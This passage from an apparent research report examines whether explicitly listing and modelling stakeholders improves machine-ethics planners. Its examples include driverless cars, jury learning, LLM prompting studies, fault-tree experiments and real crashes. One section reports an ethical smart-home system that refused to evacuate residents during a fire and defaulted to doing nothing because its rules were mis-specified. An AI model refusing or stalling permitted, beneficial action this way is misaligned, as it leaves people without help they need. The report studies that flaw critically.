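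This failure is hard to notice. The system would still count as inclusive because every member of the community has a model, even though models that are uninformative about the machine's effects protect no one. It would always return a policy, and its price of morality would be zero because it behaves exactly like a car with no ethics. By contrast, the Golden Rule planner without informative correspondence functions returned no policy until the tolerance reached 60, which would alert an engineer.

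The ablation shows that information about effects matters, but it leaves open whether information about individual differences does, because all the vehicles shared one model. Its evenly spread probabilities are also the extreme case of ignorance, and a real designer is more likely to have functions that are partly wrong.

### How much data an individual model needs

To learn how people differ, a designer needs data from observations, interviews or some other source, and there may be very little for any one person. A separate model fitted to a few noisy observations of one person can be less accurate than a single model for everyone.

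Suppose that CONTINUE changes road users' welfare by +3 on average, with a standard deviation of 4 between individuals. The designer can observe each person's welfare change, but every observation has a random error with a standard deviation of 8. A pooled model assigns +3 to everyone, so its expected squared error is the variance between individuals, 4² = 16. A separate model assigns each person the average of their own n observations, so its expected squared error is 8²/n = 64/n. The separate model is therefore more accurate only if the designer has more than four observations per person.

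Statisticians often use a compromise called partial pooling, which moves each person's estimate towards the group average:

estimate = w · (person's own average) + (1 − w) · (group average), where w = n / (n + 4)

The 4 in the formula for w is the ratio of the two variances, 64/16. This ratio is larger when the observations are noisier relative to the real differences between people, and a larger ratio makes the estimate rely more on the group. The expected squared error is 64/(n + 4), which is lower than that of either alternative for any number of observations.

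| Observations per person | Separate models | One pooled model | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 3.2 |

Partial pooling can fail the person whom the explicit list was supposed to protect. In the cyclist example, if the designer has two observations that happen to average the true value of −5, the weight w is 1/3 and the estimate is +0.33. The Golden Rule test, with a tolerance of 2, then accepts CONTINUE. If further observations kept the same average, the designer would need seven in total before the estimate fell below −2 and the test rejected the action.

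Separate models detect real losses sooner than partial pooling does, but they also raise more false alarms. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then after two observations a separate model detects the cyclist's excessive loss about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent under partial pooling. However, each motorist who really gains 3 has a 19 per cent chance of appearing to lose more than 2, compared with 0.4 per cent under partial pooling. With three such motorists, separate models would wrongly block CONTINUE almost half the time.

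It is better to apply the moral test to the uncertainty as well as the estimate. Given the cyclist's two observations, partial pooling implies a 24 per cent chance that the true loss exceeds 2. A designer could forbid any action with more than a 20 per cent chance of causing someone a loss that large. This would block CONTINUE for the cyclist, but not for someone with no observations, whose chance of such a loss is 11 per cent. The designer would have to choose the 20 per cent limit on moral rather than statistical grounds.

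The designer also has to choose which group's average to use. The cyclist's estimate was too high because it moved towards the average for all road users. If cyclists usually lose about 5, pooling with other cyclists would have helped. Much of the benefit of individual modelling may therefore come from recognizing the right types of people.

### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), an older study, measured how much accuracy comes from group membership and how much from individual records. It used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, the raters disagreed with each other 35.9 per cent of the time.

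A standard classifier learns one combined rating per comment, which mostly reflects the views of the largest group. Jury learning instead predicts how each rater would respond, using numerical representations of the comment, the rater's groups (such as gender, race and political affiliation) and the individual rater. A practitioner then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws raters who fit and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result. Jury learning infers each rater's views from past ratings, whereas an earlier system, WeBuildAI, had stakeholders build models of their own beliefs.

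The researchers tested three versions on 5,000 comments that were not in the training data. Each figure is the average distance between the predicted and actual rating, so lower is better.

| Information about the rater | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Groups only | 0.81 |
| Groups and individual | 0.61 |

Information about groups accounted for 0.09 of the improvement and individual records for another 0.20. The classifier without rater information also had a much higher average error for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83). The full model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62, respectively.

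Modelling raters individually also helped to predict collective verdicts. For 550 groups of ten raters, the full model's error in predicting the group's average rating was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. A utilitarian total also depends only on an average, but Gordon and colleagues explain that each rater's identity strongly influences the average in a group of ten. Individual quirks would presumably matter much less in a group of ten thousand.

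The full model is an example of partial pooling. Gordon and colleagues describe it as borrowing information between people. Without this, they say, a designer would need a large dataset from every group and every combination of groups. They also warn that the model can borrow too much when it has little data about someone. The experiment supports modelling individuals as variations on a shared pattern. It didn't test modelling them in isolation, because none of the three versions was a separate classifier trained on one person's ratings.

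This result is of limited use to designers of driverless cars for two reasons. First, the raters were norm sources, so the system predicted what they would call toxic, not how a decision would affect their welfare. Second, each rater had rated at least 20 comments. A car has no such record for a cyclist it passes once, so it can use only information about that type of person. The groups-only version is the closest equivalent, and it improved on the standard classifier by less than a third as much as the full model did.

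Practitioners make different choices when they can specify whose views count. The researchers asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed the juries of 16 of them. These juries changed the classification of 14 per cent of comments. For the jurors the moderators chose, the full model's average error was 0.62 and the standard classifier's was 1.05, so the standard classifier was least reliable for the people the moderators wanted to include.

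### Asking language models to list stakeholders first

Language models seldom have anything like a formal set of stakeholders, but a prompt can make them list stakeholders before they reach a verdict. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) tested such a prompt on four models from three companies, using 100 everyday dilemmas. The prompt requires a model to name a protagonist, list the stakeholders, project consequences two steps ahead and state what is uncertain before it commits to an action. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, up to 31 per cent of answers, depending on the model, named at most one stakeholder. With the new prompt, the figure was below 1 per cent for every model.

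That result mainly tests whether the models followed instructions, since the prompt asked for a list and the researchers counted who was on it. It does show that the omissions were easy to correct. Cooper and Velásquez also had three simulated stakeholders debate a proposal, and a moderator revised it to address their objections. With the same prompt, all three accepted the revised proposal in 95 per cent of cases in one set of tests. But their agreement isn't evidence of accuracy. The compromise may have been good, or the model may have made the stakeholders too similar, like the cyclist with a motorist's value function.

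Other results suggest that models identify stakeholders more reliably than they recognize how those stakeholders differ. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) compares a language model's labels for everyday dilemmas with the majority labels of human annotators. It measures agreement with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses labels or adds false ones.

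| Question | Language model | Average individual annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected? | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Is anyone vulnerable? | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Is a child involved? | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The model matched people at identifying who was affected but was clearly worse at identifying vulnerability, which ought to change the verdict. It gave the same vulnerability label in all three runs for 126 of 135 dilemmas, so repeating the question would seldom have exposed a mistake.

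A model must also weigh the interests it has identified. *MoReBench* (2025) tests this with 1,000 moral scenarios and 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Some criteria cover identifying the relevant considerations, including the people affected, and others cover explaining how those considerations interact. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, overlooked the patients in a dilemma about using AI for mental health assistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro met the smallest share of the identification criteria, 32.1 per cent, and the larger of two Qwen3 models met the largest, 69.1 per cent. All 14 models scored lower on the criteria about weighing considerations, by 1.4 to 9.5 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced these, and another language model graded the responses, but the pattern held across six model families.

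Prompts can also determine how much the list of stakeholders affects the model's final judgement. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt in which the model describes each stakeholder's emotions, needs, biases and social role, and then judges whose perspective is "most justified". A model could describe the cyclist's loss in detail and then disregard that loss because it found a motorist's perspective more justified.

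It is harder to establish whether listing stakeholders improves the verdict itself. In *Skin-in-the-Game*, Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues (2024) tested a sequence of prompts on language models that are now well out of date. The model had to identify the stakeholders, examine the main character's motives, explore the consequences for each stakeholder, imagine being each one, assess the best and worst cases, and summarize. They compared this with a direct question, ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and a "thought experiment" method that also uses several rounds of questions but only one perspective. In one benchmark, the model read two unrelated situations and had to say whether the first, the second, both or neither involved clear wrongdoing, so guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time.

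| Model | Direct question | Step by step | Thought experiment | Skin-in-the-Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42% | 52% | 54% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 60% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 37% | 50% | 58% |
| Ada (a small, older model) | 23% | 23% | 21% | 24% |

The method helped the more capable models and did almost nothing for Ada, which performed at about chance level. When the researchers added the steps one at a time, the largest improvements came from imagining each stakeholder's position and from assessing risks, rather than from listing the stakeholders. This fits the lane-closure ablation, in which a list of stakeholders was useless without information about effects. Assessing stakeholders separately wasn't always better. When the risk step considered only the best case, accuracy was 60 per cent with separate assessments and 65 per cent with one assessment of the whole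 situation. For the worst case, the figures were 59 and 62 per cent. Sel and colleagues suggest that the overall assessment worked better because the model had already considered each stakeholder in the previous step.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the format. When the researchers put all the questions in one prompt instead of a series of prompts, accuracy fell to 20 per cent, lower than when they asked the question directly. A designer who only adds "consider all stakeholders" to a prompt therefore can't count on the improvement in the table.

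Sel and colleagues also offer a theorem that bounds the error in a model's estimate of an action's value. Generating more scenarios reduces part of this error, but not the part that comes from misjudging how likely the scenarios are. The theorem also assumes that the combined stakeholder utilities are correct, so it can't show that the model has represented the stakeholders' interests accurately. The benchmark can't show this either, because its answers record whether the main character did something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. One item is about someone who fakes a stomach ache to leave work early, and a model can answer it correctly without estimating how the lie affected the colleagues who stayed.

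## Does a required list stop designers forgetting people?

A designer can write a lane-keeping duty without asking what cyclists or road workers need, because the duty requires only the car's position, the edges of the lane and a penalty for crossing them. If the designer must list the stakeholders, others can at least check the list for gaps. Nashed and colleagues therefore expect designers to forget fewer people when a list is required than when the moral community is left implicit. They also think that AI ethics researchers often fail to state whose interests count.

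The requirement works best for people whom the designer has already named. If "cyclist" is on the list but has no value function, the planner can't calculate Nextᵢ for the cyclist, and an engineer will notice the error. If nobody thought of cyclists, the planner doesn't need a value for them and returns a policy as usual. The requirement can then help only by making someone ask who else the car affects. Whether this works depends on how well people notice what a list leaves out. Experiments about cars that won't start provide some of the most relevant evidence on this.

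### What people did with half a list

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to assess the risks of complex systems such as nuclear waste stores. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge a tree when some of its branches are missing. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) retold the experiments with the main figures in *Facts vs. Fears* and summed up the result as "out of sight, out of mind".

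Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many delays each branch caused. One group saw the full tree, and two other groups each saw a tree with three branches removed. All three groups' instructions included a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

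| Share of failures attributed to | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
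| "Other" if students had fully allowed for the missing branches | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

When a branch was removed from the diagram, its share should have moved to "all other problems", because the removal doesn't make cars more reliable. Instead, the students gave most of it to the branches they could still see. When the researchers removed starting, ignition and mischief, which together had a share of 39 per cent, "other" rose by only 6.2 points, about a sixth of the missing share. When they removed battery, fuel and engine, "other" rose by 14.9 points, 28 per cent of the missing share.

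The last row of the table uses estimates from the students who saw the full tree, not repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people's estimates depend on the diagram, but it does not show which estimates were most accurate. A second study repeated the result and also asked how likely a failure to start was, whatever the cause. People who saw a shortened tree gave lower estimates than people who saw the full one.

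Expertise helped only partly. The researchers also tested professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. The 16 who saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches gave "other" 21.5 per cent, but the estimates of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree implied it should have been 44.1 per cent. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to omissions as the students. That may be slightly harsh, since the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing share to "other" and the students moved only 16 per cent, but both groups of mechanics were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches.

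### Applying the result to a list of people

The experiments give Nashed and colleagues some support, because people gave more attention to an item when it was named. Students who saw the battery branch blamed it for 26.4 per cent of failures, while students who didn't see it gave only 22.7 per cent to all unlisted causes combined, including the battery. A designer would probably give more attention to cyclists if they had their own entry than if the list only had an entry for "other road users". Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they showed it as two branches. Splitting "vulnerable road users" into cyclists and pedestrians might have the same effect.

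The same figures are also evidence against using a partial list. Students who saw half the causes treated the diagram as nearly complete, despite the warning and the catch-all branch. A designer who lists motorists and pedestrians and adds a line for "others" may likewise assume that the line covers everyone else and spend almost no time on it.

The analogy has limits. The students divided up the causes of a mechanical fault and had no people to protect. They also judged somebody else's diagram, whereas designers often write the list themselves. Those designers may know better than anyone how hastily they wrote it, but they have already included everyone who came to mind. Every group saw some version of the tree, so the experiments can't show whether a partial list is worse than no list.

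The right remedy depends on why people fail to allow for missing items. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means people give too little weight to causes that don't come to mind. A designer with this problem needs prompts, or colleagues with different experience. Ambiguity means the boundaries between categories are unclear, so people may assign a missing cause to a branch they can see. A designer might similarly treat someone on an electric scooter as a cyclist, and clearer definitions would help. Credibility means people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. In that case, a manager could label the list as an unfinished draft.

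### Stakeholders that software teams overlooked

Software engineers have long tried to list a system's stakeholders before building it. They include anyone who can influence the project or is affected by it, but they still miss some people. In 2010, Soo Ling Lim and two colleagues introduced StakeNet, a method for finding missing stakeholders through referrals. An analyst asks a few known stakeholders to recommend other people and roles, then asks those people to do the same, and so on. The recommendations form a network, and the analyst ranks stakeholders by their position in it.

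Lim and colleagues tested StakeNet on a completed project for a system with 30,000 users, surveying and interviewing 68 stakeholders. To measure what the method missed, Lim compiled a comparison list of 85 people from interviews and from documents covering the project from its start until after deployment, according to the software engineering blog Shape of Code. Using StakeNet, they found a high proportion of the stakeholders and their roles. They also identified a critical role that the project had overlooked, an omission that had seriously affected its success.

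This is better evidence about forgetting than the fault trees, because it concerns a real project and real people. It shows that a professional team can miss someone important and that other stakeholders can point out the omission. But the reference list existed only because the project had finished, so a team still at work can't calculate how many people it has missed.

Simple arithmetic shows when referrals work. If each person consulted has a probability q of mentioning a given party, and their answers are independent, the chance that all k people fail to mention it is

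P(missed) = (1 − q)ᵏ

If 20 people are asked and one in ten would mention a particular party, the chance that they all miss it is 12 per cent. If only one in a hundred would mention it, the chance is 82 per cent. Real answers aren't independent, since people who work together tend to know and forget the same people. Referrals therefore work well for a department that some colleagues deal with every week, but badly for a pedestrian whom nobody on the project has met, unless someone thinks to name pedestrians as a class.

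Lewellen, in *A comprehensive approach to identifying key stakeholders in complicated software ecosystems*, reports that requirements managers are more optimistic. They believe they can identify all key stakeholders if they have expert knowledge and do enough analysis and investigation. They may be right about the *key* stakeholders, who influence a product's direction and funding and have reasons to make themselves known. Their belief is less reassuring for people who have no influence on the product and may be hurt by it. The managers are also judging whether a list is complete, which the students and mechanics did badly.

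### Asking a language model who is missing

A designer can also ask a language model for suggestions. In 2023 Zana Buçinca and colleagues described AHA!, a tool that combines ways a planned AI system might misbehave with the people it might affect. Crowd workers and a language model then write examples of harm for each combination. Together they produced more varied examples than either did alone. Nine professionals in responsible AI reviewed the results, and participants reported finding stakeholders they believed they would otherwise have missed. They also noted that the tool can replace thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing a long list of them.

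Farsight, a tool that Zijie Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, shows developers news stories about related incidents while they write a prompt for a new application. It also proposes uses, stakeholders and harms, which the developer can edit. In a study of 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants who had used Farsight became better at identifying harms on their own. They also said the tool encouraged them to focus on end-users, which is useful, although end-users are the stakeholders a developer is least likely to forget.

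Neither study had a reference list like Lim's, so neither could count the stakeholders that both the tool and its users missed. The language models behind both tools are also several generations old. In the previous section's comparison of everyday dilemmas, a newer model matched human annotators at identifying who was affected. But the description of such a dilemma usually mentions the people affected, while a design brief for a merging car may mention only motorists. A current model would very likely add cyclists and road workers. It is harder to know whether it would add groups that people seldom write about, because the designer and the model may both overlook them.

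The participants in the AHA! study disagreed about whether to use the tool at the start or as a later check. The fault-tree results favour a later check. A designer who begins with a model's fluent list of 15 groups may see no reason to look for more. If designers write their own list first, they can compare it with the model's and find groups that either list missed.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

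On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never as a pedestrian. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the Board found that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

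The software's predictions depended on these classifications. Whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it did not detect that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but a built-in one-second delay, intended to prevent false alarms, held back its response. The Board identified the immediate cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticized Uber's safety procedures.

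A list of stakeholder classes would probably not have exposed the design flaw. Uber's software already had a category for pedestrians, but its engineers had made too narrow an assumption about where pedestrians would be. In the notation of Nashed and colleagues, the class was on the list, but its set of states Sᵢ lacked "crossing away from a crosswalk". An explicit model does require the designer to write out those states, which gives reviewers a chance to notice that one is missing. But a designer who thinks of pedestrians only at crosswalks could still complete the model without seeing a gap.

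Like "all other problems" in the fault tree, the "other" category did little to make up for what the named categories left out. A general duty can sometimes protect a person whom the list fails to describe. For example, a simple rule to slow down for any unidentified object near the car's path might have protected Herzberg without classifying her. But it would also make the car brake for plastic bags, the kind of false alarm the delay was meant to prevent.

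### A person the car lost track of

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and released the findings in January 2024. The car had failed to locate the pedestrian accurately at the moment of impact and had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after that kind of collision. Her legs were visible in one camera's view after the impact, but the software neither classified nor tracked them as a person. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions.

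Here too, the designers knew about pedestrians as a class. The failure came on the road, when the car lost track of one particular person. In a planning model, the correspondence function would be wrong about that person's state. Cruise's software did not use the moral tests described in this report, but those tests show why a complete list wouldn't have helped. Suppose moving the car would reduce a trapped person's welfare by 1,000 points. If the model assigns zero probability to anyone being under the car, the expected loss is also zero, and the Golden Rule test permits the car to pull over at any tolerance.

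If the model remained uncertain and assigned even a 1 per cent probability to someone being under the car, the expected loss from moving would be 10 points. That exceeds a tolerance of 2, so the car would stay where it was. But a stationary car can block an ambulance. The designer has to decide how low the probability must be before the car moves, and adding more names to the list doesn't determine that threshold.

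### When a list looks finished

Critics can argue that explicit lists do harm by seeming complete when they are not. A team with a signed-off list of 20 stakeholder groups may stop looking for others, whereas a team that knows it has only a lane-keeping duty may stay alert to what that duty leaves out. Slovic and colleagues give a similar example from flood control. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they also give people a false sense of security and encourage building on the flood plain, so the average yearly loss can end up larger than before. The fault-tree results make the objection plausible for lists, although no experiment described here measured whether designers search less after completing one.

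Outside review is one reply, and it works best if the reviewer writes a separate list before seeing the designer's. Someone who starts from the designer's list is in the position of the students with a shortened tree. Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of how many parties neither person named. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ entries and m entries in common, the estimated total is

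N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

Suppose the designer lists 12 groups and the reviewer lists 10. If 8 groups appear on both lists, the estimated total is 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one group is missing. If only 4 appear on both, the estimated total is 30. The two lists together contain 18, so about 12 are missing, and the team should keep looking.

The estimate assumes that the two people's omissions are unrelated. If they have similar backgrounds, they will tend to name and overlook the same groups, and the large overlap will make the list look more complete than it is. A second engineer from the same office is thus a poor choice of reviewer. Nashed and colleagues doubt that crowdsourcing can replace meetings with the affected communities, because its results are too general for a particular application. The boundary problem also remains, since two reviewers who disagree about what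 counts as being affected aren't trying to complete the same list.

Teams can also treat the list as permanently unfinished. *Best practices for software maturity improvement* (2020) describes this practice at GÉANT, an organization that connects Europe's national research and education networks. A project team first considers who could affect the project or be affected by it, and looks at similar projects for ideas. It then publishes the list, updates it periodically and uses referrals to find people it has missed. Publishing the list lets people notice that they aren't on it.

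The GÉANT practice also includes looking for a dominant stakeholder with the greatest interest in the outcome and categorizing stakeholders by their relevance to the project. This makes sense for managing a project but is less suited to deciding whose interests a machine should consider. A passing cyclist has almost no relevance to a car company's project but may have more to lose from it than anyone else. A team using the practice for ethics should rank stakeholders by how much they could lose.

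Designers can most easily revise a system after deployment when the harm it causes is sudden and visible. Slovic and colleagues point out that people had long recognized accidents to miners as a harm of coal power, but were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because it killed someone and the car's equipment recorded it. If the same car had made cyclists slightly less safe on thousands of roads, people might never have known that the design needed changing.

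## What hidden assumptions does explicit modelling expose?

After listing a stakeholder, a designer still has to model them. The utilitarian test and the Golden Rule need a value function, an impact function and a correspondence function for each party. To write these, the designer has to decide what that party wants, what the machine does to them and where they are. Nashed and colleagues expect this work to uncover assumptions that could otherwise cause unintended harm. A designer who writes a lane-keeping duty also makes assumptions about the same things, but the duty has no place to record them.

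### Every driver wants what the car wants

In the lane example, Nashed and colleagues assumed that every driver shares the car's goal, so waiting one step is equally bad for each of them.

Suppose an ambulance is waiting in the closing lane and three cars are queuing behind the self-driving car. Compared with CONTINUE, ALLOW reduces the ambulance's delay by two steps and delays each of the three drivers by one. If the model subtracts 1 point per step of delay for everyone, ALLOW is worse by 1 point, and a utilitarian test with a tolerance below 1 requires the car to shut the ambulance out. If the model subtracts 10 points per step for the ambulance and still 1 for each driver, ALLOW is better by 17 points.

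A reviewer could find this mistake quickly, because the ambulance would have its own value function, copied from a commuter's. But a simple duty to give way to emergency vehicles would have avoided the mistake without an estimate of anyone's welfare.

The correspondence and impact functions contain assumptions too. The model assumes that no other vehicle can share the car's place at the front of its lane, but a motorcyclist could pull up alongside. It also assumes that the driver behind notices the gap after a merge and takes it. Nashed and colleagues think impact functions could also help with questions of liability, because an inspector could check whether a system had full information about an action's possible consequences.

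### A driver's points and a patient's points

Adding up welfare also requires an assumption about how one party's points compare with another's. Suppose the value function of a patient in the ambulance runs from −1,000 to 0, and a driver's runs from −20 to 0. The machine must choose between action X, which harms only the patient, and action Y, which harms only the driver.

| Action | Who loses | Change in points | Change as a share of that party's range |
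|---|---|---|---|
| X | Patient | −100 | −0.1 |
| Y | Driver | −10 | −0.5 |

A utilitarian planner that adds the raw points chooses Y. If the designer normalizes both value functions, as Nashed and colleagues suggest, so that they run from −1 to 0, the planner chooses X.

Both methods set an exchange rate r, the number of the driver's points that one of the patient's points is worth. Y is the better choice when 100r is more than 10, so when r is more than 0.1. Adding raw points sets r at 1, and normalizing sets it at 20/1,000, or 0.02. The designer has to decide on moral grounds whether r should be above or below 0.1.

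Normalizing also makes the verdict depend on the worst state the designer includes. If the patient's worst state were a serious injury worth −150, the harm from X would equal two-thirds of the patient's range and the planner would choose Y. When the designer adds death to the model, every lesser harm to the patient counts for less. The Golden Rule has the same difficulty. If the tolerance is 0.2 of each party's range, the patient may lose 200 points from an action but the driver only 4.

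Even a single scale can imply an exchange rate that its designer would reject. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that values an injury at −10 and a death at −100. Ten injuries then count as much as one death, which they think is counterintuitive.

### What outsiders found in published reward functions

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from 19 publications on self-driving cars. A reward function describes what the car is trained to achieve, not how each stakeholder fares, but it consists of the same kind of numbers as a value function. The researchers devised eight checks that readers can apply to those numbers.

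One check is to find the indifference point, where a reward function rates a risky option and a safe one equally. Suppose a car receives 1 point for arriving, −100 for a collision that ends the trip and 0 for staying parked. If the chance of a collision is p, the trip is worth (1 − p) − 100p, which is zero when p is 1/101. The car will set out whenever the chance of a collision is below about 1 per cent. A designer might consider −100 a severe penalty without realizing that it allows almost one collision in every hundred trips.

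Most of the published functions, and sometimes all of them, failed the tests in the first three checks, including this one. In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward also encouraged particular ways of driving instead of measuring only results. One function penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

These flaws were in explicit numbers that specialists had written and published, but they weren't always easy to see. Knox and colleagues typically had to correspond with the researchers to get a full description of the reward function for the ten papers they studied most closely. Applying the checks is also laborious. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating reward functions, and judged it impractical to check by hand for unintended incentives in a domain as complex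 as driving.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a mistake in their own work. They were using Juno, a program that can apply several ethical theories, to control a smart home. Here it applied the principle of double effect, a rule from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. They wanted the system to turn on the lights and evacuate the residents if there was a fire at night, but it would not do so.

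The simplified model they published has these parts:

- **Actions:** turn the lights on, and attempt an evacuation. The house can do either, both or neither.
- **Background:** there is a fire.
- **Consequences:** the lights are on, people can see, people leave the house, people are safe, and there is danger in the house.
- **Causal links:** people can see if the lights are on or it is daylight. An evacuation attempt gets them out if they can see. They are safe if they leave or if there is no danger.
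- **Utilities:** −1 for the lights being on and +10 for people being safe. The model lists no others, so the rest count as 0 here.
- **Intentions:** the intended consequence of turning on the lights is that the lights are on, and the intended consequence of an evacuation attempt is that people leave.

An option is permissible only if it meets five conditions. The table applies them to turning on the lights and evacuating at night, first with the published utilities and then with two changes discussed below.

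| Condition | As published | Cost moved from lights to electricity | Safety also listed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The action itself isn't bad | Pass (0) | Pass | Pass |
| 2. No intended consequence is bad | **Fail** (lights on, −1) | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Some intended consequence is good | **Fail** (−1 and 0) | **Fail** (0 and 0) | Pass (+10) |
| 4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
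| 5. The total is positive | Pass (+9) | Pass (+9) | Pass (+9) |

Dennis and Fisher attribute the refusal to the fourth condition. In their model, one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Without the lights, people could not have seen their way out, so a consequence worth −1 was a means to their safety. The theory forbids this, however small the harm.

With the published utilities, the second and third conditions fail as well. The lights being on is an intended consequence with a negative value, and no intended consequence has a positive one, because the model never lists safety as something the house intends. The third condition would fail even in daylight, when nobody needs the lights. The working model may not have had all these faults, since the published one is a simplification. (The second condition also differs slightly between the text, which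 allows an intended consequence worth 0, and the formula, which does not. The table follows the text, as do Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*.)

The other options fail too, so the principle permits nothing, not even inaction. Turning on the lights without evacuating gives a total of −1. Trying to evacuate in the dark gets nobody out, so its total is 0, as is the total for doing neither. This reasoning depends on a fire making the house dangerous. Dennis includes that causal link in an earlier version of the model in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, but the 2024 listing omits it.

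### Whose loss is the −1?

Dennis and Fisher explain the −1 as resource consumption, but the model doesn't assign it to anyone. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues), which introduced Juno, attaches a similar −1 to electricity and notes that turning on lights is bad for the environment. But the residents are the only people whose interests that model records.

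Whether the refusal makes sense depends on whom the −1 affects. If it is the residents' electricity bill, they would surely pay it to escape a fire. If it stands for people harmed by emissions, the house would be harming outsiders to save the residents. Double effect is meant to restrict that sort of trade, although the harm here is tiny. An explicit moral community would have required the designer to put the −1 in a particular party's value function. The smart home's model specifies consequences but not whom they affect, so it supports the claim about listing stakeholders only indirectly.

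Another Juno model does record who is affected. It marks each consequence as good or bad for a given person and applies Kant's rule against using people merely as a means. When noisy children disturb a parent, the house can turn on a games console to quieten them, but only if the children also benefit from the parent's goal. The model assumes that they benefit when the parent is wrapping Christmas presents but not when the parent is watching television, so the house turns on the console only in the first case. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is open to argument, and a parent who disagrees can see which entry to change.

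### A repair, and the limits of sign-off

Dennis and Fisher say that the team behind Juno could not agree on a satisfactory solution to the evacuation problem. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then have no cost, and the electricity use would be a side effect that nobody needs in order to escape. The verdict on the fourth condition changes because the designer has drawn the causal links differently, even though the facts about the house are the same.

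As the table shows, this repair is not enough for the published model. The house would still refuse to evacuate until someone listed safety as an intended consequence or gave leaving the house a positive value. The earlier version also assigns −1 to leaving the house, which makes leaving itself a harm that leads to safety. Moving the negative value of the lights doesn't fix this. In the paper that introduced Juno, leaving has a small negative value by default, but this rises to 0 when there is a fire.

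Dennis and Fisher argue that a system still needs verification after stakeholders have approved an explicit model of its values and priorities. Some researchers hope this approval will prevent such errors, because they consider the approved system correct by construction. But each line of the smart home's model looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed what the lines imply together. They had missed it themselves because they had not fully grasped the conditions of the theory they were using.

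### When no policy passes

In the smart home, the lack of any permissible action could have served as a warning. But when Juno finds no permissible action, it defaults to doing nothing. An outside observer therefore can't tell whether the system found no acceptable option or chose inaction.

The planner that Nashed and colleagues built handles this differently, because it reports that no policy passes before anyone deploys the car. For the Golden Rule, the lowest tolerance at which a policy exists is

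τ_min = max over s of min over a of maxᵢ [Nowᵢ(s) − Nextᵢ(s, a)]

or 0 if this is negative. For each state, the formula finds the action that keeps the largest individual loss as small as possible. It then takes the state where that loss is greatest.

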